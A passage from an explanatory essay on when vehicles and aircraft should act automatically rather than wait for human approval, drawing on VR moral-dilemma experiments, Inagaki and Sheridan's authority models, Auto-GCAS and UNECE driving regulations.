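Slow understanding would matter less if people who answered in a hurry still answered well. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University tested whether they do in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). They put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles, including objects, animals, people and groups, emerged from fog, usually in both lanes but sometimes in only one. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys but could not brake. They had four seconds to decide in nine of the trials and one second in another nine, and a rising tone indicated how much time was left.

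In trials with an empty lane, participants had no reason to hit the only obstacle, so hitting it counted as a mistake. They hit it in 2.8 per cent of these trials when they had four seconds and 12.0 per cent when they had one. Pressing keys at random would have given 50 per cent. The design implies only about a hundred such trials for each time limit, so these rates represent roughly three errors and a dozen, respectively.

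Sütfeld and colleagues also fitted a model that gives every obstacle a single value and predicts that people will spare the one with the higher value. It predicted 92 per cent of the choices people made in four seconds and 81 per cent of those they made in one. The difference in value between the most and least valued obstacles was half as large when people had one second. The researchers could not tell whether people's preferences had weakened or whether they had pressed the wrong key more often.

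A rough calculation suggests that pressing the wrong key explains most of the drop in the model's success. Suppose the error rates from the empty-lane trials apply to every trial, and each error reverses the choice the person meant to make. An increase in errors from 2.8 to 12.0 per cent would then lower the model's success from 92 to about 84 per cent, roughly three-quarters of the observed drop. If this explanation is right, most people still knew what they wanted after one second but were worse at carrying it out. That is somewhat reassuring about their values, but a car that followed their answers would still act on the mistaken key presses.

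Freezing does not explain the errors, because participants changed lanes more often with one second to decide than with four (1.04 times per trial, compared with 0.82). With four seconds, they were slightly reluctant to leave their lane when the two obstacles were of similar value, but with one second this reluctance disappeared. Their errors included steering into the wrong lane as well as staying in it. A car that treats silence as a refusal would guard against freezing, but it would still swerve if someone said yes by mistake.

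The participants also had an easier task than a person in a real car would. They had practised, they knew that a choice was coming, and they could see two options whose outcomes were certain. Sütfeld and colleagues say that such situations usually allow much less than one second. They conclude that people are "ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly", and that an algorithm's choice can be largely preferable under high time pressure.

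People can be very consistent when they have more time. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), from the same research group, describes an experiment in which 189 participants had four seconds to decide. When one person stood in one lane and two, four or six in the other, between 177 and 182 participants spared the larger group. In other trials, participants could save a group in the road by hitting one person on the pavement or by driving off a cliff themselves. Most behaved as if they had a threshold, sacrificing the one person or themselves once the group was large enough. Only 2.6 per cent of the pavement trials and 5.2 per cent of the cliff trials did not fit this pattern.

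The virtual car was travelling at 36 km/h. At that speed, a real car braking at the 8 m/s² used in the street case stops in a little over six metres. Participants' control ended 15 metres before impact, so a car with working brakes could have stopped even after the four seconds were over. Four seconds are enough for consistent moral choices, but a car with that much time at this speed can stop instead of asking for one. Faulhaber and colleagues doubt the value of returning control to the driver in a dilemma, since with so little time it might "amount to no decision".

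### Does time pressure change moral judgement?

Outside driving research, psychologists usually study how time pressure affects moral choices with trolley problems, in which a person can save several people by harming one. They call the choice that saves the most people utilitarian and the choice that follows a rule, such as never killing anybody, deontological. In an influential theory, the psychologist Joshua Greene proposes that a quick emotional response leads people to follow the rule, and that overriding this response takes slower reasoning. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (2026) describes the usual prediction that people in a hurry have less mental capacity for weighing outcomes and so become less utilitarian.

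Some experiments support this. Sütfeld and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Suter and Hertwig in which participants had to either answer within eight seconds or think for three minutes before answering. The hurried group gave fewer utilitarian answers, but only in dilemmas with a strong emotional conflict, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley.

Later results are less clear. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) found that neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task changed the moral judgements of more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Suter and Hertwig's two experiments had 67 and 80 participants, so the larger study deserves more weight. However, Tinghög and colleagues also mention a series with 508 participants that did find an effect.

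Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the reverse of Greene's prediction among 119 female Japanese students. In the standard trolley problem, 52.9 per cent of intuitive answers were utilitarian. The figure fell to 43.7 per cent after deliberation and 37.0 per cent after a group discussion. So there is no reliable rule for correcting a hurried answer, and a car could not assume, for instance, that someone who hastily refuses a swerve would have approved it after some thought.

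None of this research tested decisions made as quickly as a crash would require. Participants under time pressure typically had eight to ten seconds, with a written description of the situation. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that a choice made in one second may be purely intuitive and fall outside these theories.

### When pilots had to approve the machine's plans

Aviation offers a more direct test of asking for permission, an approach called management by consent. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied 30 pilots of the Boeing 757, an airliner with a highly automated cockpit. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents under this approach while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse a plan or intervene. Some conflicts arose because an instruction contained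 incompatible goals, and others because the automation carried out a sound instruction incorrectly.

The pilots often missed the conflict and let the plan go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the cockpit systems and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next.

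The same thing could easily happen in a car. A driver who is asked "Swerve left?" learns the direction, but not how far the car will go or that a cyclist is coming the other way. The driver may agree, expecting a small movement within the lane, and the car may then cross the centre line. A fuller question would take longer to hear. The pilots were also trained professionals, already at the controls, in a descent that normally lasts many minutes. Better displays might have helped them, since feedback was part of the problem, but nobody can read a detailed display in half a second.

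### Is a one-second yes informed consent?

In medicine, informed consent requires that the patient understands what the doctor proposes, knows the alternatives and can refuse. Jason Millar's comparison between the tunnel case and end-of-life treatment relies on this model. But a patient can usually ask questions and take a day to think, and a driver with one second can do neither. If she says yes, her answer won't show whether she weighed the pedestrian against the cyclist, trusted the car, or gave the quickest reply to a loud voice.

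One way to tell these apart is to ask whether she would have refused a bad proposal. Permission works as a safeguard only if people sometimes withhold it for good reasons. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study often failed to refuse bad proposals, though they had more time and far better training than a driver would. In the Osnabrück experiment, about one choice in eight was wrong when the right answer was obvious and the participants were already looking at the road.

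A serious counterargument is that a fast answer can still be the person's own. Tinghög and colleagues describe psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people reach most moral judgements by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. If he is right, ten minutes of thought would mainly add justifications. In line with this view, Tinghög and colleagues found no effect of time pressure in their own experiments, and a simple scale of values still predicted four-fifths of the one-second choices at Osnabrück.

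A slower answer may even be less sincere. Participants choosing between hitting a man and hitting a woman hit the man in four of five cases when they had four seconds to decide, and in three of seven when they had one second. Sütfeld and colleagues speculate that the wish to make a good impression needs time to take effect, but they caution against reading much into so few cases.

The reply is strongest when the person has seen what is at stake, as the people in the virtual car had. Someone who cares about cyclists cannot act on that concern if she hasn't noticed the cyclist, and noticing is the part that takes several seconds. If she said yes without noticing, her answer would express a value, but it would be about a different situation from the one she is in.

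Sütfeld and colleagues note that people rarely blame a driver for a bad choice in an emergency, because she had incomplete knowledge and only a fraction of a second to decide. If those conditions excuse her when she steers, it is hard to see how an answer she gives under them could authorise the car to steer for her. And if her values are stable enough to shape an answer given in one second, the car could have asked about them before the journey, when she had time to think.

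## When should a machine act without waiting for approval?

If nobody can give a considered answer in a second, a car that waits for one loses braking time for little benefit. Many engineers have nevertheless held that machines should wait, on the principle that "the human must have final authority over the automation", which is part of an approach called human-centred automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) set out this principle and then challenge it in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*.

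One argument for requiring human approval is that an operator who is held responsible for safety needs the power to decide what the machine does. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires every driver to be able to perform all necessary manoeuvres at all times. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if a human must always be in control, a car may warn its driver but may not brake on its own. Inagaki's 2003 chapter also gives a practical reason for requiring approval. Computers sometimes fail, so an operator whose computer can take over at any time may have to monitor it constantly, on top of her own job.

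Inagaki and Sheridan use concerns about responsibility to defend machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine temporarily takes control without a human's instruction. When there is too little time for anyone to decide and act, they think it may be unwise to blame the operator just because she held all the authority.

The systems engineer William Rouse argued in 1988, in a passage Inagaki quotes in the 2003 chapter, that people have the least attention to spare for managing an aid when they most need its help. Someone with time to instruct and supervise it, he added, could probably do the task without it. The chapter also reports mixed results from laboratory tests of who should switch automation on. In one experiment, people managed a task more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to switch it on. In another, this worked less well when their workload could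 change abruptly or unexpectedly, as it does in an emergency.

### Should the car warn the driver or brake for her?

Inagaki and Sheridan examine a common kind of emergency. The vehicle ahead slows sharply, and a distracted driver does not brake. Her car's computer classifies the traffic situation as safe or unsafe. If the result is "unsafe", it checks whether she is already braking. If she is not, the car can either warn her or apply the brakes itself. The chance of preventing the accident is:

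with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies the situation as unsafe when it really is unsafe. P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it registers no action by the driver when she is taking none. P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates an action after a warning. The two formulas differ only in this last factor, which appears in the one for warnings. Since it cannot exceed 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does, and more if some drivers ignore the warning or react too late.

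Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer recognises 95 per cent of dangerous situations and 98 per cent of failures to brake, and that 60 per cent of drivers respond to the warning. A warning then prevents the accident with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.56, and automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. Better sensors would raise both figures, but even perfect sensors would leave a gap, because 40 per cent of drivers would still not respond to the warning.

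The result follows from the model's assumptions, not from crash data. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two checks fail independently and that the brakes work when applied. The model is still useful because it shows where the human affects the outcome. It also applies to a request for permission if the last factor becomes the chance that a person understands the question and approves in time. In the street case, 0.6 is probably too high for that factor, because the car has 0.93 seconds before it must brake and a supervising driver takes about 1.2 seconds on average to take over, even under the best conditions. If three in ten drivers answered in time, asking would prevent the accident with probability 0.28.

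### Stopping a driver from changing lanes

A driver may also be about to do something dangerous. Suppose she is preparing to change lanes and has not noticed a faster vehicle coming up behind in the next lane. The computer infers her intention, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane change is safe. It can warn her, stiffen the steering wheel so that she has to push harder (soft protection), or ignore her steering for a moment (hard protection). The chance of preventing the accident is:

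with hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

with soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

with a warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Here P("A"|A) is the probability that the computer detects the driver's action when she is about to take it, and BO means that she breaks it off. Suppose the first two factors are 0.9 and 0.98, and drivers break off in 80 per cent of cases when the wheel stiffens and 60 per cent when they hear a warning. The results are then 0.88 for hard protection, 0.71 for the stiffened wheel and 0.53 for the warning. These values are also invented. Hard protection does best because it doesn't depend on the driver changing her mind.

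### What about false alarms?

In both models, it is better to take the decision away from the driver, as long as the danger is real. The main objection is that the computer will sometimes be wrong. In a safe situation (S), the braking system intervenes needlessly with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). The formula is the same for a warning, so needless warnings are as frequent as needless braking. But a needless warning annoys the driver and may make her distrust the system, while needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision.

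The error rates are equal only if both systems decide at the same moment. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more information, but the driver then has less time to react to a warning. Automatic braking doesn't have to leave time for the driver to react, so it can wait longer. A car that asks or warns has to do so earlier, on weaker evidence, and will probably be wrong more often.

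In the lane-change case, the three methods also have the same error rate, but their mistakes have different effects. Hard protection stops the driver from making a safe lane change, soft protection lets her override it, and a warning only annoys her. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can easily make such mistakes rare. Engineers tend to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk.

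Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention if a car performed every safety action for them. Inagaki replied in 2011 that this is unlikely with a system that acts only in emergencies. A driver rarely sees such a system work, and by relying on it she would risk her life to free up only a few seconds. This argument is weaker for a car that also steers and brakes in normal traffic, because its driver can free up the whole journey by not paying attention.

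### A simple rule for acting or asking

The balance between missed dangers and false alarms can be put into a simple rule, devised for this question and not taken from the literature. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, q the probability that asking works in time, L the loss from a crash and C the cost of a needless action. If the car acts unasked, its expected loss is (1 − p)C, because it sometimes brakes for nothing. If it asks, its expected loss is p(1 − q)L, because some answers come too late. The car should therefore act unasked when:

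p(1 − q)L > (1 − p)C

This is the same as requiring p to exceed C/(C + (1 − q)L). The table gives this threshold for two invented ratios of L to C.

| Chance that asking works (q) | Threshold if a crash is 100 times as costly as a needless action | Threshold if it is 10 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.4% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 9% |

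With L = 100 and C = 1, a car whose driver nearly always answers in time should ask if the threat is less than 9 per cent likely to be real. If the driver cannot answer in time, the car should brake whenever that likelihood is above 1 per cent.

Such low probabilities can easily arise in traffic, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the situations a computer checks is dangerous, and the computer recognises 95 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags one safe situation in a thousand as dangerous. About eleven in twelve of its alarms will be false, so p is roughly 8.7 per cent. Under the rule, a car with L = 100 and C = 1 should ask if q is 0.9 and brake if q is 0.6.

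The rule favours asking because it assumes that a question has no drawbacks and that the person always refuses a needless action. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, however, airline pilots often let bad plans through. If people approved half of all needless actions, the 9 per cent threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. But C may be larger than it looks. A driver whose car stops hard for no reason eleven times for every real danger may switch the system off and lose its protection.

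Both probabilities also change as a crash approaches. As the sensors gather evidence, p moves towards 0 or 1, while q falls because less time remains for an answer. Asking could therefore be worthwhile five seconds before a crash but not one second before, even with the same people and equipment.

### Who should decide to abort a takeoff?

Inagaki analysed an aviation case in which who is best placed to decide changes within seconds. An engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. The pilot should abort the takeoff if the aircraft is below a critical speed, called V1, and otherwise continue, climb and make an emergency landing. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of runway it has used and other conditions.

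The rule is simple, but pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies aborting and begin to pull back the throttles. The alert may be false. A pilot may also hesitate because a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of engine failure.

Inagaki's model includes false alerts, mistaken or hesitant pilots, and different costs for wrong and late decisions. He compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does, given that an alert has sounded. His 2003 chapter summarises the results:

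- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation.

So neither a pilot nor a computer should always decide. Inagaki calls the general approach situation-adaptive autonomy.

The message "Engine failure" means "abort" before V1 and "continue" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In 1999, he and two colleagues tested such improvements and found that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between pilot and computer did.

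Aircraft designers already limit the alarms pilots hear during takeoff. If an engine catches fire, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1, the speed after which the pilot should continue the takeoff. An earlier alarm could only distract the pilot.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Airliners carry two systems that warn of a collision but leave the manoeuvre to the pilot. TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The enhanced ground proximity warning system compares the flight path with a terrain database. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares the time these systems give a pilot with the time a car can give a driver. The table also includes the automatic ground collision avoidance system,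 or Auto-GCAS, which the US Air Force uses in fighters.

| System | Time available | Who carries out the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS advisory | 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach; the pilot should respond within 5 | Pilot |
| Ground proximity warning | 20 to 30 seconds before impact, after a first caution at 40 to 60 | Pilot |
| Collision warning in a car | A few seconds | Driver |
| Auto-GCAS | An alert pilot's last chance comes at about 1.5 seconds | The aircraft, if the pilot does not |

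Even with this much time, pilots sometimes fail to carry out the right manoeuvre. In July 2002 two airliners with TCAS were on course to collide over southern Germany. One crew received a TCAS instruction to descend and the other to climb, but both descended and the aircraft collided. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was heading for a mountain near Cali, Colombia, when the ground warning sounded. The pilot pulled up at once and applied maximum thrust, but forgot that the speed brakes were still extended, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the speed brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and that no pilot would want them extended at maximum thrust. He would let a machine take such life-saving actions without an explicit command if the operator had approved them beforehand.

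Fighter pilots can also lose consciousness in hard turns, which makes a warning useless. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, who developed Auto-GCAS, argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) that any further large fall in accidents would require aircraft that take control and then hand it back. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins the instant the predicted flight path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.

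This is management by exception. Aviation Today (2018) reports that extensive testing set 1.5 seconds as the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent the crash. A pilot who has not reacted by then is probably unconscious or disoriented, so the aircraft can safely take over. The same inference would not work in the street case, because an attentive driver may need up to 1.5 seconds to respond to something unexpected. A driver who has done nothing after 0.93 seconds may be about to brake.

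Auto-GCAS ranks avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, explains how these priorities work in practice. The system switches itself off if it cannot verify its sensor readings, because a wrong manoeuvre could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing unless a collision is imminent, because pilots turn off systems that keep interfering.

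Engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit to find out what they would regard as interference. The "nuisance budget" was the time between the point where an automatic recovery would stop being a nuisance and the last point where the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues later interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the absence of false alarms. The pilots also liked the two arrows on the display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches, and they liked that the system flew a manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. These pilots had unusually long experience of the system, so ordinary users might take longer to trust it.

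These priorities look much more cautious about intervening than a rule that makes a car brake at a 1 per cent risk. The difference is mostly in timing. A fighter can pull up so sharply that waiting adds almost no risk until the last moment, and by then the system can be nearly certain that it needs to act. It is also easier to predict a collision with a stationary mountain than with a moving pedestrian.

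The system's record so far is good. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. These figures come from the manufacturer and the Air Force, and nobody can prove that every pilot would otherwise have crashed, but some cases leave little doubt. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre and came round as the aircraft was already recovering. The US Navy is preparing to install the system on two types of aircraft.

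Light civil aircraft cannot climb as steeply, so a system for them may have to choose whether to climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) draw on 53 test flights of an experimental version. They want the pilot to be able to disconnect the system immediately. They also propose that regulators accept a small risk that the system will create a new danger, because it would prevent many more deaths. A regulator who approves automatic braking in cars has to accept a similar trade-off.

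### Do people accept machines that act unasked?

Drivers seem to accept some kinds of automatic action more readily than others. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings, automatic action and no support in a driving simulator. Both kinds of support helped prevent accidents, and participants accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. Drawing on this experiment and a second one from 2008, Inagaki and Sheridan report that warnings were less effective than automatic action when drivers disregarded them. They also report that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, although it prevented more accidents.

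Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but not let it stop them from doing what they want, and they offer soft protection as a compromise. The simulated computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so participants did not experience a needless emergency stop, and real drivers may be less willing to accept the machine's intervention.

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation needs their approval to act, over management by exception and full automation. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them at some point, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both.

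These answers do not show what pilots would want in an emergency like the street case, because the time pressure would favour management by exception while the highly critical decision would favour consent. Preference is also a poor guide to performance, since Olson and Sarter's pilots made their mistakes under the arrangement most pilots say they want.

### Choices between victims

All these models assume there is a right action. When the vehicle ahead slows sharply, the driver needs to brake, and the only questions are whether the danger is real and whether she will respond. But in a dilemma where a crash is unavoidable, the car and the driver could agree on every fact and still not know whether to swerve.

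The act-or-ask rule has the same limitation. For braking, C is the harm from a needless stop. For the swerve, C includes injury to the cyclist or the cyclist's death, even if the danger to the pedestrian is real. Suppose the car is certain that it will hit one of them and that no answer can come in time, so p is 1 and q is 0. The choice then depends only on whether harm to the pedestrian counts for more than harm to the cyclist. Sensor data can help estimate how badly each would be hurt, but not how to weigh one person's injury against another's. A low q means the driver is unlikely to answer that question in time, but it doesn't determine what the answer should be.

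This also limits what we can conclude about cars from the success of Auto-GCAS. Pulling a fighter away from a mountain normally endangers nobody else. Automatic braking is similar in this respect, so the Auto-GCAS record supports it much more than it supports automatic swerving.

The lane-change model can even hide a choice between victims. Suppose the driver in the street case starts to swerve left to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Her car detects the cyclist, classifies the swerve as unsafe and blocks it with hard protection. The car then hits the pedestrian instead of the cyclist, yet under the model this counts as an accident prevented. With soft protection, the driver could still complete the swerve if she had time to feel the resistance and push harder.

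## When do today's cars ask a person for approval, and what happens if no answer comes?

Regulators have already decided, for each design, when a car must wait for a person and for how long. Many of their rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Authorities in Europe, Japan and many other countries use its technical standards to approve new car models. The United States has its own standards, and carmakers there certify their own cars.

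### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking works to the shortest deadlines, and it brakes without asking for the driver's approval. Under UN Regulation No. 152, which covers cars and vans, the system must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes for a vehicle ahead. If it could not predict the collision that early, or if the obstacle is a pedestrian, it may warn and brake at the same moment. It must then command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². The driver can interrupt it with an action that suggests she is aware of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or switching on an indicator. For cars and vans in the European Union, a draft annex from the Council of the EU lists the version of the regulation called the 02 series of amendments.

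Few drivers could use the 0.8 seconds to veto the braking. In the street case, the warning and the braking could start together, leaving no time for a veto.

The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, also makes the car warn and then brake. Under the version that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2024, new cars must comply from September 2029. A car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle from up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. It must also brake for pedestrians at speeds of up to 73 km/h. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles. The industry's main trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so the date and details may change. Most new American cars already brake automatically because twenty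 carmakers promised in 2016 to make some form of the system standard.

### What a Level 3 car does when a collision is imminent

A driver at Level 3 may be watching a film when the danger appears. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so one could not legally be driving in the street case. At up to 60 km/h, they must still avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h.

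Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent if the car cannot avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². For a stationary obstacle, that point comes 1.4 seconds before impact at 50 km/h and 3.6 seconds before impact at 130 km/h (using the formula v/2a). The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary and steering where appropriate. It shows the driver a visual signal but does not ask for approval.

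At 130 km/h on a dry road, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² could in theory wait another 1.3 seconds and still stop in time, but the regulation does not let the system use those seconds to consult a person.

The requirement for vehicles that cut in leaves even less room. The system must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that moves into its lane if, at the moment of intrusion, the time to collision is greater than:

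closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The requirement applies if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. It allows the time needed to brake at 6 m/s² plus 0.35 seconds for everything else, a total of 1.5 seconds at a closing speed of 50 km/h. A simple button press takes about that long, so a car that waited for a person's approval could not reliably meet the requirement.

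UNECE rules are stricter about swerving than about braking. The car must normally stay inside its lane markings. It may cross them in an emergency only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear, and only if crossing is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for other road users. It must not hit anyone in its new path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. It should also avoid swerving around a danger that was within sensor range before becoming imminent, presumably because the car should have slowed down earlier. If these rules applied in the street case, the car could not swerve towards the cyclist and would brake in its lane, whatever the driver answered.

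According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed requirements allow exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the risk has passed. It may also weaken or ignore the driver's steering, braking or acceleration if that input would create an imminent collision risk. This is close to the hard protection that drivers in Inagaki and Sheridan's experiments did not fully accept.

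### Ten seconds to take over

The same car does call on its driver when there is more time. A transition demand may follow from roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or the end of the motorway. For an event that the system knows about in advance, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, the demand must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The sequence is then:

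- At the start, the driver gets a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops.
- After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more insistent and includes vibration.
- After 10 seconds at the earliest, if the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop.

The system keeps driving throughout. During the minimal risk manoeuvre, it switches on the hazard lights and aims to slow at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes, and is otherwise its own lane. At 130 km/h, a car that did not slow down during the 10 seconds would travel 361 metres in that time and another 163 metres while stopping, a total of 524 metres in about 19 seconds. After a severe failure, the system may skip the 10 seconds and begin to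 stop immediately.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover times from simulators, though not always enough to understand the traffic fully. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, UNECE requires the system to confirm that he is attentive before it hands over control, for example because he is looking at the road or the mirrors. This check guards against a driver who grabs the wheel by reflex, but it cannot establish whether he has understood what he sees.

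The system also checks beforehand that the driver will be able to respond. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles, it issues the demand immediately.

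### Lane changes that the driver must confirm

Some driver-assistance systems request the driver's approval before a manoeuvre. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, defines a manoeuvre as any movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. It distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the system starts by itself.

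When confirmation is needed, the system shows the driver a visual request and must give her "sufficient time" to answer, but the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds. The car stays where it is if she does not confirm, or if the system is already warning her to pay attention.

The car changes lanes only if the driver approves and the system then confirms that the target lane is clear, that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and that the car can complete it. The system may not even propose a manoeuvre if it detects that the move would force other road users to brake or swerve unreasonably.

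This is management by consent, and it works because an unanswered question does little harm. If the driver misses the car's request to overtake, the car stays behind a lorry for a few more minutes. UNECE does not extend this arrangement to collisions. A car with such a system must also have automatic emergency braking, which brakes without asking the driver and which the assistance system may not suppress.

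### Lane changes without confirmation

The original version of Regulation 171 left the section on system-initiated manoeuvres empty, but later amendments filled it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a vehicle-rule tracking website, describes a 01 series of amendments that permits these manoeuvres and lets the system skip some of its reminders to hold the wheel. A United Nations notification (2025) confirms that no country applying the regulation objected within six months and that the amendments became binding on 26 September 2025.

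The 02 series goes further by permitting system-initiated manoeuvres such as overtaking, with hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on the wheel on every type of road, including city streets, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels. A UN working party endorsed the text in January 2026, and the countries that apply UN regulations adopted it that June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Amendments take effect only after a further six months, and only if there are too few objections to block them, so the 01 series was still in force in early December 2026.

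These changes reverse what happens when a driver doesn't respond. Under the confirmation rule, the car stays in its lane if she misses the message. With a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car notifies her, gives her time to react, and goes ahead if she does nothing, an approach known as management by exception. As a safeguard, a camera checks whether she is looking ahead, and the system may not start a manoeuvre if it detects that she has disengaged.

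ETSC objects to that safeguard because eye tracking can show where a driver is looking but not whether she is paying attention to the road. It argues that people grow less attentive as systems become more capable. The driver is still fully responsible in law. ETSC calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have someone monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. It also complains that the European Union has no central agency to collect data on crashes involving these systems and investigate them, as NHTSA does in the United States.

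Some governments also had doubts. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* record that the Chinese delegate asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anybody had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway's delegate raised a similar question and worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the task force didn't answer the Chinese delegate's question, replying that each phase added new uses and was not meant to repair safety problems in earlier versions. The chair of the working party then invited all delegations to send safety data, which suggests that the working party had little.

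Still, ETSC bases its argument on general research about attention, not on crash figures for these manoeuvres. A system might also choose better moments to change lanes than a distracted driver would. The change matters here because missing a message used to be harmless, whereas an inattentive driver now depends on the car having judged the gap correctly.

The working party has since proposed tightening some details. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a supplement to the 01 series, scheduled for a vote in November 2026. The supplement would bar the system from starting a manoeuvre if it deemed the driver disengaged for more than two seconds. For manoeuvres that need confirmation, it would again require that the driver have enough time to answer, but it doesn't specify how long.

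### What may remote assistants approve?

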